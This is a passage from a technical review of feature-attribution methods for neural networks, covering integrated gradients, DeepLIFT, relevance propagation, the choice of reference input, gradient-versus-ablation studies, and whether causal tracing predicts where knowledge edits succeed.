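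They applied integrated gradients to the hidden layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier made of residual blocks. For each of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, they computed every hidden neuron's contribution to the highest class score, using ten steps along the path. They then added up the contributions within each channel, or filter. (They write that the contributions sum to the class score. Strictly, completeness makes them sum to the difference between this score and the score at the reference.)

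To find channels that act together, Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each image's list of contributions from recurring patterns, or modes. It had three times as many modes as channels to reconstruct, but could use only a few at once. Its reconstructions explained about 85% of the variance in the contributions, averaged over the layers. In the standard version, modes can only add positive amounts, so they cannot represent a channel whose total contribution is negative. The researchers report that lifting this restriction made little difference to reconstruction quality.

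At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and they became more concentrated with depth. In early layers, a channel that contributed strongly in favour of the chosen class at some positions usually contributed strongly against it at others. In later layers, a channel's positive and negative contributions were much less correlated. Activations could not have shown this, because a ReLU never outputs a negative value.

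The modes corresponded to image classes more closely than modes learned from activations, particularly in the middle of the network, although the autoencoder had no access to the class labels. To check this, Melander and colleagues took the two modes most correlated with the class "black widow" and removed the 2% of channels that these modes weighted most. The network then mostly failed to recognise black widows but classified other images about as well as before. When they instead kept only those channels, the network could recognise little other than black widows.

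These interventions are good evidence that the contributions identify channels the network needs for a class. The interventions compare channels within one layer, and a complete attribution allows that comparison. The findings about depth concern how each layer's total is spread over its channels, since the totals must be equal across layers.

### Finite slopes in a single backward pass

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced in 2017, avoids the repeated backward passes of integrated gradients. It runs the network on the reference and on the actual input, then makes one backward pass in which a finite slope replaces the derivative of each non-linear function f:

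[f(z) − f(z′)] / (z − z′)

Here z and z′ are the values the function receives on the actual and reference inputs. A neuron's multiplier is the sum, over all paths from the neuron to the output, of the product of these slopes and the weights along each path. The neuron's attribution is its multiplier times its change from the reference. In y = min(1, a + b), if a and b each go from 0 to 1, their sum goes from 0 to 2 while the output goes from 0 to 1. The slope is therefore one half, and a and b each get an attribution of one half.

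Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Arras and colleagues used to divide a topic's score among words, works without an explicit reference. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove that one common version of it, the ε-rule, and DeepLIFT are both backpropagation with one factor changed. The ε-rule adds a small number ε to the denominator of each neuron's share to avoid dividing by zero.

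| Method | What replaces the derivative f′(z) | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f′(z), unchanged | x |
| Relevance propagation (ε-rule) | f(z)/z | x |
| DeepLIFT | [f(z) − f(z′)] / (z − z′) | x − x′ |

For ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, which is also its derivative. In a network that uses only ReLU, the ε-rule is therefore the same as multiplying the input by the gradient, and it has the same failures. The ε-rule can also give different attributions for the same function. Suppose a network computes min(1, a + b) at the input (1, 1). If it uses a single non-linear step, the ε-rule gives a and b one half each. If it computes the function as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), the ReLU is inactive and both get zero. DeepLIFT gives each one half in either case, because it also uses the activations on the reference input, where the ReLU is active.

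If the ReLU network also has no biases, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients with a reference of zero both give the same result as the other two methods in the table. Integrated gradients does so because multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number does not change its gradient. Agreement between the four methods on such a network is therefore not evidence that any of them is right.

Finite slopes cause problems when a network multiplies two activations. Ancona and colleagues use the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂), whose output rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (2, 1). DeepLIFT, in their formulation, attributes 1 to each input, for a total of 2. It counts the interaction twice because it multiplies the change in each factor by the final value of the other. Integrated gradients attributes 0.75 to x₁ and 0.25 to x₂, which sum to the change in output.

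Products of this kind are common in language models, because an attention head multiplies attention weights by the values it reads. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, solve the problem by splitting the interaction. If a product uv changes because both factors change, then

change in uv = (mean of v) × (change in u) + (mean of u) × (change in v)

where each mean is over the reference run and the actual run. This equation is exact. In the example, both factors go from 0 to 1, so their means are one half and each input gets one half.

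DeltaTrace measures how much the words of a prompt support a fixed response. Its reference is the same prompt with the words in question masked by the end-of-text token. It explains the difference in the response's log probability between the two prompts. For each operation in the model, DeltaTrace finds slopes that convert the changes in the operation's inputs exactly into the change in its output. One backward pass then combines these slopes as backpropagation combines derivatives.

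Liang and colleagues prove that the resulting attributions add up to the measured difference. The proof starts at the output, where the slope is 1 and the contribution is the whole difference. Because the slopes at each operation are exact, replacing the contribution of the operation's output with the contributions of its inputs leaves the total unchanged. Repeating this replacement leads back to the words of the prompt. The theorem covers any network without loops whose operations all have such slopes.

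Exact slopes also work for the saturated attention head from the discussion of attribution patching, where the derivative missed almost all of the fall in attention. The slope between the two runs is 0.088, and multiplying it by the change of 10 in the score gap gives the full fall of 0.88.

The equal split is a reasonable convention, but the theorem does not require it, because giving the entire interaction to u or to v would also preserve the total. The argument also applies to any complete set of hidden activations between the prompt and the output, so if researchers used the slopes to score hidden layers, every layer would again receive the same total. Liang and colleagues score only the words of the prompt. On most of their retrieval and reasoning tests, DeltaTrace did better than the other methods they tried.

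### Rules that ignore later layers

Some altered backward rules also discard negative terms, which tends to produce cleaner pictures. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) tested eight families of altered rules for image classifiers, including relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT. They found that all except DeepLIFT can produce explanations that hardly depend on the parameters of later layers. The gradient at a layer has the opposite defect, because it leaves out the upstream derivatives.

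A rule that passes back only positive contributions multiplies by a matrix without negative entries at every layer. Under mild conditions, a long product of these matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which maps every vector to a multiple of the same vector.

Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron in the previous layer and 30% to the second. The second passes 40% to the first neuron in that layer and 60% to the second. The table compares an explanation that starts with all the relevance on "cat" with one that starts with all of it on "dog".

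| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% and 0% | 0% and 100% |
| 1 | 70% and 30% | 40% and 60% |
| 2 | 61% and 39% | 52% and 48% |
| 5 | 57.2% and 42.8% | 57.0% and 43.0% |

After five layers, the explanations of "cat" and "dog" are almost the same. The layers nearest the output determine which class the network predicts, but they have almost no effect on the explanations.

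Sixt and colleagues confirmed this on a small network and two large ones, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images for each. They started the backward pass from two random vectors instead of a class score and compared the results. For almost all the affected rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the results point in the same direction. The maps for the correct class and for a random class were nearly identical, and the maps changed little when they replaced the weights of later layers with random numbers.

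DeepLIFT does not ignore later layers because it tracks positive and negative contributions separately and switches them when they pass through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed in the same way as the other rules. The version of relevance propagation that matches gradient × input also takes later layers into account, and Sixt and colleagues class it as a gradient method. Relevance propagation therefore ignores later layers under some of its rules but not others.

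They suggest that few people noticed because most test images contain only one object. A map that highlights a dog looks like a good explanation of "dog", even if the map for "cat" would highlight the same pixels.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain that the maps still look sensible because filtering out negative terms makes them resemble the input. In a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough neurons, the map is approximately the input image, so a recognisable picture does not require training. Zheng and colleagues defend these methods by interpreting the maps as the input information that the network uses, not as scores for the inputs. On that interpretation the maps may be useful, but they do not measure contributions.

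### The choice of reference

The main objection to path methods is that someone has to choose the reference, and the choice can change the result. For y = min(1, a + b) at the input (1, 1), integrated gradients gives the following attributions.

| Reference (a, b) | Output at the reference | Attribution to a | Attribution to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
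| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All four rows satisfy completeness, so that property can't be used to choose between them. A black image is a common reference for image inputs. The formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the reference, so black pixels always get an attribution of zero, even in a picture of a black cat.

The choice of reference has a large effect in practice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which proposes a different path, compares references on 500 ImageNet images. On a test that adds and deletes pixels, ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.16 with a black reference and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the image. The proposed path's scores varied much less, from 0.31 to 0.35.

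Such tests cannot independently identify the best reference, because they delete a pixel by replacing it with another value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves for a linear model that the best method depends on the replacement. Integrated gradients and gradient × input are optimal when the test replaces pixels with zero, while the plain gradient is optimal when it replaces them with random noise. A test that fills in zeros therefore favours methods that treat zero as absence.

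One reply is to average over many references. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several versions of this approach, including expected gradients, which usually draws its references from the data. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any single reference, but it also changes what the attribution measures. If the references for min(1, a + b) are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in equal proportions, a and b get only 0.125 each, because the output is already 1 at three of the four. *FRInGe* places the reference among the network's possible predictions instead of among its inputs. Users then don't have to pick a neutral image, but they still have to decide what counts as a neutral prediction.

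Medical researchers often prefer a reference that differs from the input in one meaningful respect. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifiers of tissue slides, reports that of the usual references, a list of zeros may have an unintended meaning for the network, and the average of the data tends to favour the most common class. For a slide with a tumour, the method therefore takes its reference from slides without one.

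*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses a counterfactual, a healthy version of the same patient's image, as the reference input. If the two images differ only where the disease is, integrated gradients gives every other pixel an attribution of zero. These zeros follow from the subtraction in the formula, whatever the classifier does. A classifier might rely on a hospital's label in the corner of the scan, but the label would get no attribution because it is in both images. The paper also proves that a small error in the counterfactual can change the attributions only a little, but even an accurate counterfactual can only explain why the network distinguishes the two images, not show everything the network depends on.

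Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed 105 works in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They recommend that researchers report the reference with the result. Plain gradients need no reference only because they describe the effects of very small changes instead of contributions. Removing a component also requires choosing what replaces it. Any measure of contribution involves a choice of this kind, and using a reference makes it explicit.

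*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes this as an advantage, because choosing a reference makes the question explicit. Weather and climate models have no natural state that represents absence. Depending on what needs explaining, a researcher might compare a forecast with the average for that day of the year, with another forecast, or with a different run of the same model. The overall average state is a riskier choice because the system may never be in that state, in which case the reference input would be unlike anything in the model's training data.

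## How well gradients predict measured contributions

Several recent studies compare the gradients of trained components with the effects of removing them. Their results range from near-perfect agreement to slightly negative correlations. Layer depth probably explains much of this range. Gradients tend to be larger in early layers, so they predict contributions well in networks whose early layers matter most and poorly in networks whose late layers matter most.

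### Heads in small transformers

Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of whole numbers from 1 to 99. Each network had four layers, each with four attention heads and a feed-forward block, for a total of 20 components. The training lists contained three to seven numbers. Ye then tested the networks on lists of eight to eleven numbers, aiming for a length at which each network got between 20% and 75% of the lists completely right.

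On these longer lists, Ye compared each component's weight-gradient score with the effect on accuracy of removing that component by mean ablation. Ye used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation averaged 0.72 over nine networks that reversed lists and 0.27 over ten that sorted them. Correlations for individual sorting networks ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages of 0.73 and 0.34.

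Ye calls a component a "Hidden Hero" if it ranks at least six places higher by removal effect than by gradient, and a "Gradient Bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient. The abstract reports that removing Hidden Heroes lowers accuracy by 36.4 percentage points. That figure comes from reversal, the task on which gradients did well. The sorting results point the other way:

| Task | Rank correlation | Accuracy lost without the top two Hidden Heroes | Accuracy lost without the top two Gradient Bloats |
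|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0.72 | 36.4 points | 10.1 points |
| Sorting | 0.27 | 13.9 points | 25.4 points |

On sorting, deleting the pair with the smaller gradients did less damage on average than deleting the other pair. The losses varied greatly between networks, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points for the Gradient Bloats. The reversal figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Ye picked the Hidden Heroes partly for their large removal effects.

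Ye attributes the sorting result to redundancy. Removing one Gradient Bloat lowers accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing a network's Gradient Bloats together lowers it by 43.8 points. The joint drop is 14 times the average drop from removing one component, but Ye describes it as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict. If the effects added up, removing four components would do four times as much damage as removing one, even without redundancy.

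The paper does not state how many components each joint removal included. It counts 35 attention heads as Gradient Bloats across the ten sorting networks, or 3.5 per network. If Ye removed all of them, the individual effects would predict a drop of about 11 points, and the joint drop is about four times that. The separate test on pairs gives a similar ratio, since the joint drop of 25.4 points is about four times the 6.2 points predicted by two individual drops of 3.1. The interaction seems real on average, but much smaller than the headline figure. In one network it had the opposite sign, since the joint drop was 14 points, less than twice the average individual drop of 9.

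Redundancy explains why removing one of these heads does little harm, but not why their gradients are large. Redundant parts can have gradients of zero, as the two in the function min(1, a + b) do. The large gradients probably have more to do with which layer the heads are in. In the sorting networks, the average gradient size per head was 0.139 in the first layer, 0.172 in the second, 0.093 in the third and 0.052 in the fourth. Of the 35 Gradient Bloats, 21 were in the second layer and none in the fourth, which had 17 of the 31 Hidden Heroes.

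Ye also argues that individual heads have stable roles, because the same two heads in the second layer were Gradient Bloats in six of the ten networks. But the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so a head's number has no meaning across networks. With 21 Gradient Bloats spread over four heads, each head would be a Gradient Bloat in about five networks by chance. The pattern across layers is much stronger evidence than the pattern across heads.

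The two measurements also depend largely on different examples. Removing a component can reduce accuracy only on lists the network gets right, whereas the loss gradient comes mostly from numbers it gets wrong. This may weaken the correlation on both tasks, so it does not explain why the correlation differs between them.

### Whole layers in larger networks

*CascadeFormer* compares each layer's accumulated weight gradients with the effect of skipping that layer in the finished network. For language models, the measure of performance is perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the actual text.

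The rank correlation was 0.62 for a 16-layer transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters and 0.83 for ResNet-50, which has 16 residual blocks. It was 0.99 for LayerSkip, a version of the transformer with extra losses at its intermediate layers. These losses increase the gradients in the early layers and train those layers to produce usable predictions on their own. The paper therefore treats the 0.99 as a consistency check and relies on the other two results.

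All three correlations may reflect depth alone. According to *CascadeFormer*, the measured gradients rank the layers in the same order as their fan-in (the number of terms in a layer's gradient). In an ordinary residual network, ranking layers by fan-in amounts to counting them from the output. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the values, so if the two orders match exactly, numbering the layers backwards from the output would predict the removal effects as well as the gradients do, without training the network or running backpropagation.

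The same problem affects the paper's pruning test, which deletes the layers with the smallest accumulated gradients. The comparison below is between this gradient criterion and a Taylor score. Accuracy is measured on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible of four endings and guessing would score 25%.

| Layers removed | Perplexity, accumulated gradient | Perplexity, Taylor score | Accuracy, accumulated gradient | Accuracy, Taylor score |
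|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 24.7 | 38.1% | 38.4% |
| 2 | 23.2 | 127.7 | 37.2% | 36.9% |
| 4 | 59.8 | 4,715 | 33.4% | 33.6% |
| 6 | 167 | 1,193 | 29.9% | 30.5% |
| 8 | 912 | 1,403 | 28.5% | 27.8% |

The full model has a perplexity of 17.9 and an accuracy of 39%. Accumulated gradients do far better than the other method on perplexity, but the two are almost equal on accuracy. If gradient size falls steadily with depth, deleting the layers with the smallest gradients means deleting layers from the output end. The paper does not compare its method with a rule that simply deletes layers from that end.

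### Equalising gradients and repeating layers

*CascadeFormer* also reports two interventions that test whether late layers contribute little because their gradients are small. In one, the researchers scaled up every layer's gradient at each training step to match the largest. Skipping the late layers then mattered even less than before. The paper concludes that late layers lack variety in their gradients rather than size, because those gradients combine signals from fewer later blocks.

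The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the network was trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Multiplying all of a layer's gradients by the same constant therefore hardly changes the training steps. The scaling factors varied from step to step, so the rescaling had some effect, but AdamW had already removed most of the size differences that the rescaling was meant to correct. The result does suggest that raw gradient size is not what makes late layers unimportant, but it provides no direct evidence about variety.

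In the other intervention, the researchers took an eight-layer model and ran its last four layers two, three, three and five times in a row, using the same weights each time. By the paper's count, this raised the fan-in of these layers from 5, 4, 3 and 2 to 27, 33, 24 and 20. Their gradients became larger than those of the early layers, and removing them came to have a larger effect than removing the early layers.

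This result fits the paper's account, but repeating a layer also adds computation. In the three-block network, running block 3 twice would multiply its input by 1.5 twice, so the output would be 6.75 instead of 4.5. Removing the block would then lower the output by 3.75 instead of 1.5. The output gradient of its weight would rise from 3 to 9, because the weight acts twice. Both numbers increase because the block runs more often, so their rise does not show that a more varied gradient made the block more useful. Testing that would require increasing the number of gradient paths without giving the layer more computation.

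### Why the two studies disagree

The two papers use the word "gradient" for different measurements and compare them with different outcomes.

| | Ye | *CascadeFormer* |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Some of each component's weights, after training | All of each layer's weights, added up over training |
| Inputs for the gradient | Lists longer than those in training | The training data |
| Component | One attention head or feed-forward block | A whole layer or residual block |
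| Replacement | The average output, or zero | Nothing, since the signal skips the layer |
| Outcome | Share of longer lists completely right | Perplexity, or accuracy on images |
| Rank correlation | 0.72 and 0.27 | 0.62, 0.83 and 0.99 |

*CascadeFormer* and Ye's paper both find larger gradients in early layers. In *CascadeFormer*, removing early layers also tends to do the most damage, so the gradient and removal rankings agree. But in Ye's sorting networks, many of the heads that the network cannot do without are in the last layer, where gradients are smallest. Sorting requires comparing numbers across the whole list, and Ye suggests that the late layers make these comparisons.

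Ye's reversal networks support the depth explanation. Their gradients also shrink towards the output, but their rank correlation is much higher. The networks for the two tasks have the same architecture and similar gradient patterns, so the difference in correlation must come largely from where the important components are.

The size of the component probably also affects how well gradients predict its contribution. When several heads in one layer can replace each other, removing any one of them has little effect, but skipping the layer removes them all. Most of Ye's redundant heads were in the second layer, so skipping that whole layer might have had a large effect, which would have agreed better with the gradients. No experiment in either paper varies only component size, so this is a guess.

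### Neurons ranked within a layer

If depth is a major source of error, gradients should do better when they compare only components in the same layer. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, use them this way. They look for small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that work together on many prompts. For each prompt, they score every neuron by

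|activation × gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction|

and select the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then form groups of neurons that often appear in these selections together.

The test for a group uses some of the layers it spans and runs the model three times, setting different neurons in those layers to zero each time. The prediction must change substantially in the first run, which removes the group, and in the second, which removes almost all the neurons in those layers. It must stay nearly the same in the third, which keeps the group and removes almost all the others. A few neurons that score highly on a large share of prompts always stay on in the second and third runs. A score's coverage is the share of new prompts for which at least one group passes all three tests.

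| Score used to select neurons | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient for the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

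The gradient alone predicts measured contributions more than twice as well as any score without a gradient, and multiplying it by the activation improves the prediction further. That improvement is consistent with the first-order estimate of the effect of removing a component, which uses the same product.

Shuffled groups reach a coverage of 2.91%, slightly more than the scores that use only activations. Shilov and colleagues made the shuffled groups by swapping neurons within each layer between groups that had already passed the tests, so every neuron in them had first received a high activation-times-gradient score. The comparison therefore does not show that ranking neurons by activation is worse than choosing them at random.

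A separate check tested whether the method could recover 28 neurons in layer 18 that earlier research had linked to addition. The 40 neurons with the highest average scores on addition problems included 17 of them. The layer has 14,336 neurons, so 40 chosen at random would usually include none of the 28. On questions about hours, months and weekdays, the method recovered between 77% and 93% of the relevant neurons.

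These results measure how useful gradients are for finding candidates, not how closely they match each neuron's removal effect. The two differ in one of the groups, which contains six neurons that make the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. In each test below, the researchers removed nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the predictions moved from the original ones.

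| Neurons removed from the group | Average divergence from the original prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest neuron and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| These two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Removing the six neurons one at a time would make each look unnecessary, but the prediction depends on the group. The gradient score helped find them because it responded to neurons that individual removal would have missed. Under Ye's criteria, neurons like these could count as errors of the gradient, but Shilov and colleagues count them as a success because they test the neurons as a group. Not all groups are redundant in this way, and in one that copies names from earlier in a prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

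### Gradients at one point and learned rankings

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) compares gradient scores with a ranking trained directly on the effects of replacing components. At each training step, the method chooses at random how many components to keep. It replaces the activations of the rest, partly or completely, with their activations on a contrasting input, and adjusts the ranking's scores so that the model still gives its original answer. Components that matter across many sizes of the kept set end up with the highest scores.

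They tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of task and language model. The benchmark keeps the k highest-ranked components, replaces all the others with their activations on the contrasting input, and measures the margin between the scores of the right and wrong answers:

faithfulness = (margin with k kept − margin with none kept) / (full margin − margin with none kept)

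The final score is the area under this curve as the share of components kept goes from 0.1% to 100%. The learned ranking scored 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry.

A score of 5.6 means that the method is very good at separating components that support the right answer from those that oppose it. It does not mean that the method reproduces the model's behaviour 5.6 times as well, because the score would be about 1 if the kept components exactly reproduced the model's margin at every size. Leaving out components that oppose the right answer can raise the score above 1. For example, suppose three components add 3, 1 and −2 to the margin, for a total of 2. Keeping only the first two gives a margin of 4, and so a faithfulness of 4/2 = 2.

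Arora and colleagues point out this weakness and add a measure of how often the kept components still favor the right answer, with more weight on small sets. On this measure, integrated gradients comes close to the learned ranking and beats it for some types of component. The learned ranking can regain its lead if it is trained on small sets more often, but this lowers its benchmark score somewhat. The case against gradients is therefore much weaker when the goal is to find a small set of components that preserves the answer.

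Gradient methods that did badly on the benchmark ranked attention heads much as the learned method did but ranked feed-forward blocks differently, so their errors are concentrated in the feed-forward blocks. Patching each component individually, which measures its contribution directly, gave a ranking close to the learned one. So did expected gradients, a more accurate gradient method that samples gradients between the two inputs.

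The learned method also uses gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that its first training step, with ordinary gradient descent, gives on average a version of integrated gradients that is shifted by a constant and weights the path differently. Later steps recompute the gradients while many other components are partly replaced. This suggests that a simple gradient score is weak mainly because it comes from a single operating point, where every component is intact.

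### Whether contribution predicts where an edit works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing which layer supplies a fact helps people choose which layer to edit to change it. The paper used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", they added random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle". In their example, this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring feed-forward layers and measured what fraction of the lost probability returned. To edit a fact, they used ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

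At layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME to this model, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing had linked more strongly to that layer (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because there was little variation for tracing to explain. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, where failures probably account for much of the variation. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most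 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues found one of the clearest positive relationships when they trained the model to produce the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses. Even there, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success. They conclude that tracing finds where a model carries information, while editing depends on where a change can override that information. An edit to one layer can replace what several other layers have supplied.

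The three-block network has the same property. Suppose someone wants to lower its output from 4.5 to 4 by changing a single weight.

| Block | Removal effect on the output | Output gradient of its weight | Change in the weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | −0.17 |

The smallest edit is in the idle block, as its large output gradient predicts. A real edit is harder to predict because it may be too large for a first-order estimate to be accurate, and it should work without changing the model's other answers.

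Later studies have produced mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in hidden words in a text instead of always writing from left to right. In both of its models, gradient-based attribution and the removal of feed-forward layers closely agreed with causal tracing about where the model recalls facts, so gradients again predicted measured contributions well. But the correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA and only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well in many layers with low tracing scores.

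The 0.98 comes from comparing layers with one another, while Hase and colleagues' correlation of −0.13 comes from comparing different facts at one layer, so the two results do not conflict. Tracing can identify a generally good region for edits without showing which layer to edit for a particular fact. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) also found that, in models that process both speech and text, layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects gave better edits.

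The practical benefit of tracing may be small. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to layers chosen by tracing succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for editing the last three layers and 96.0% for choosing layers separately for each input. The traced layers had a clearer advantage over the last three on the paper's harder test of generalisation, with scores of 75.0 and 70.9.

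Tracing can also identify different layers for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with three differently worded prompts, and the strongest layers were 16, 12 and 20. Three prompts are only an illustration, but they show why choosing a single layer from a single trace is risky.

Researchers also use successful edits as evidence that they have found the component responsible for a behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* by searching for the best edit at a given location. They found that the best edits at randomly chosen locations could change a model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little or no evidence that the edited component was responsible for the original behaviour.
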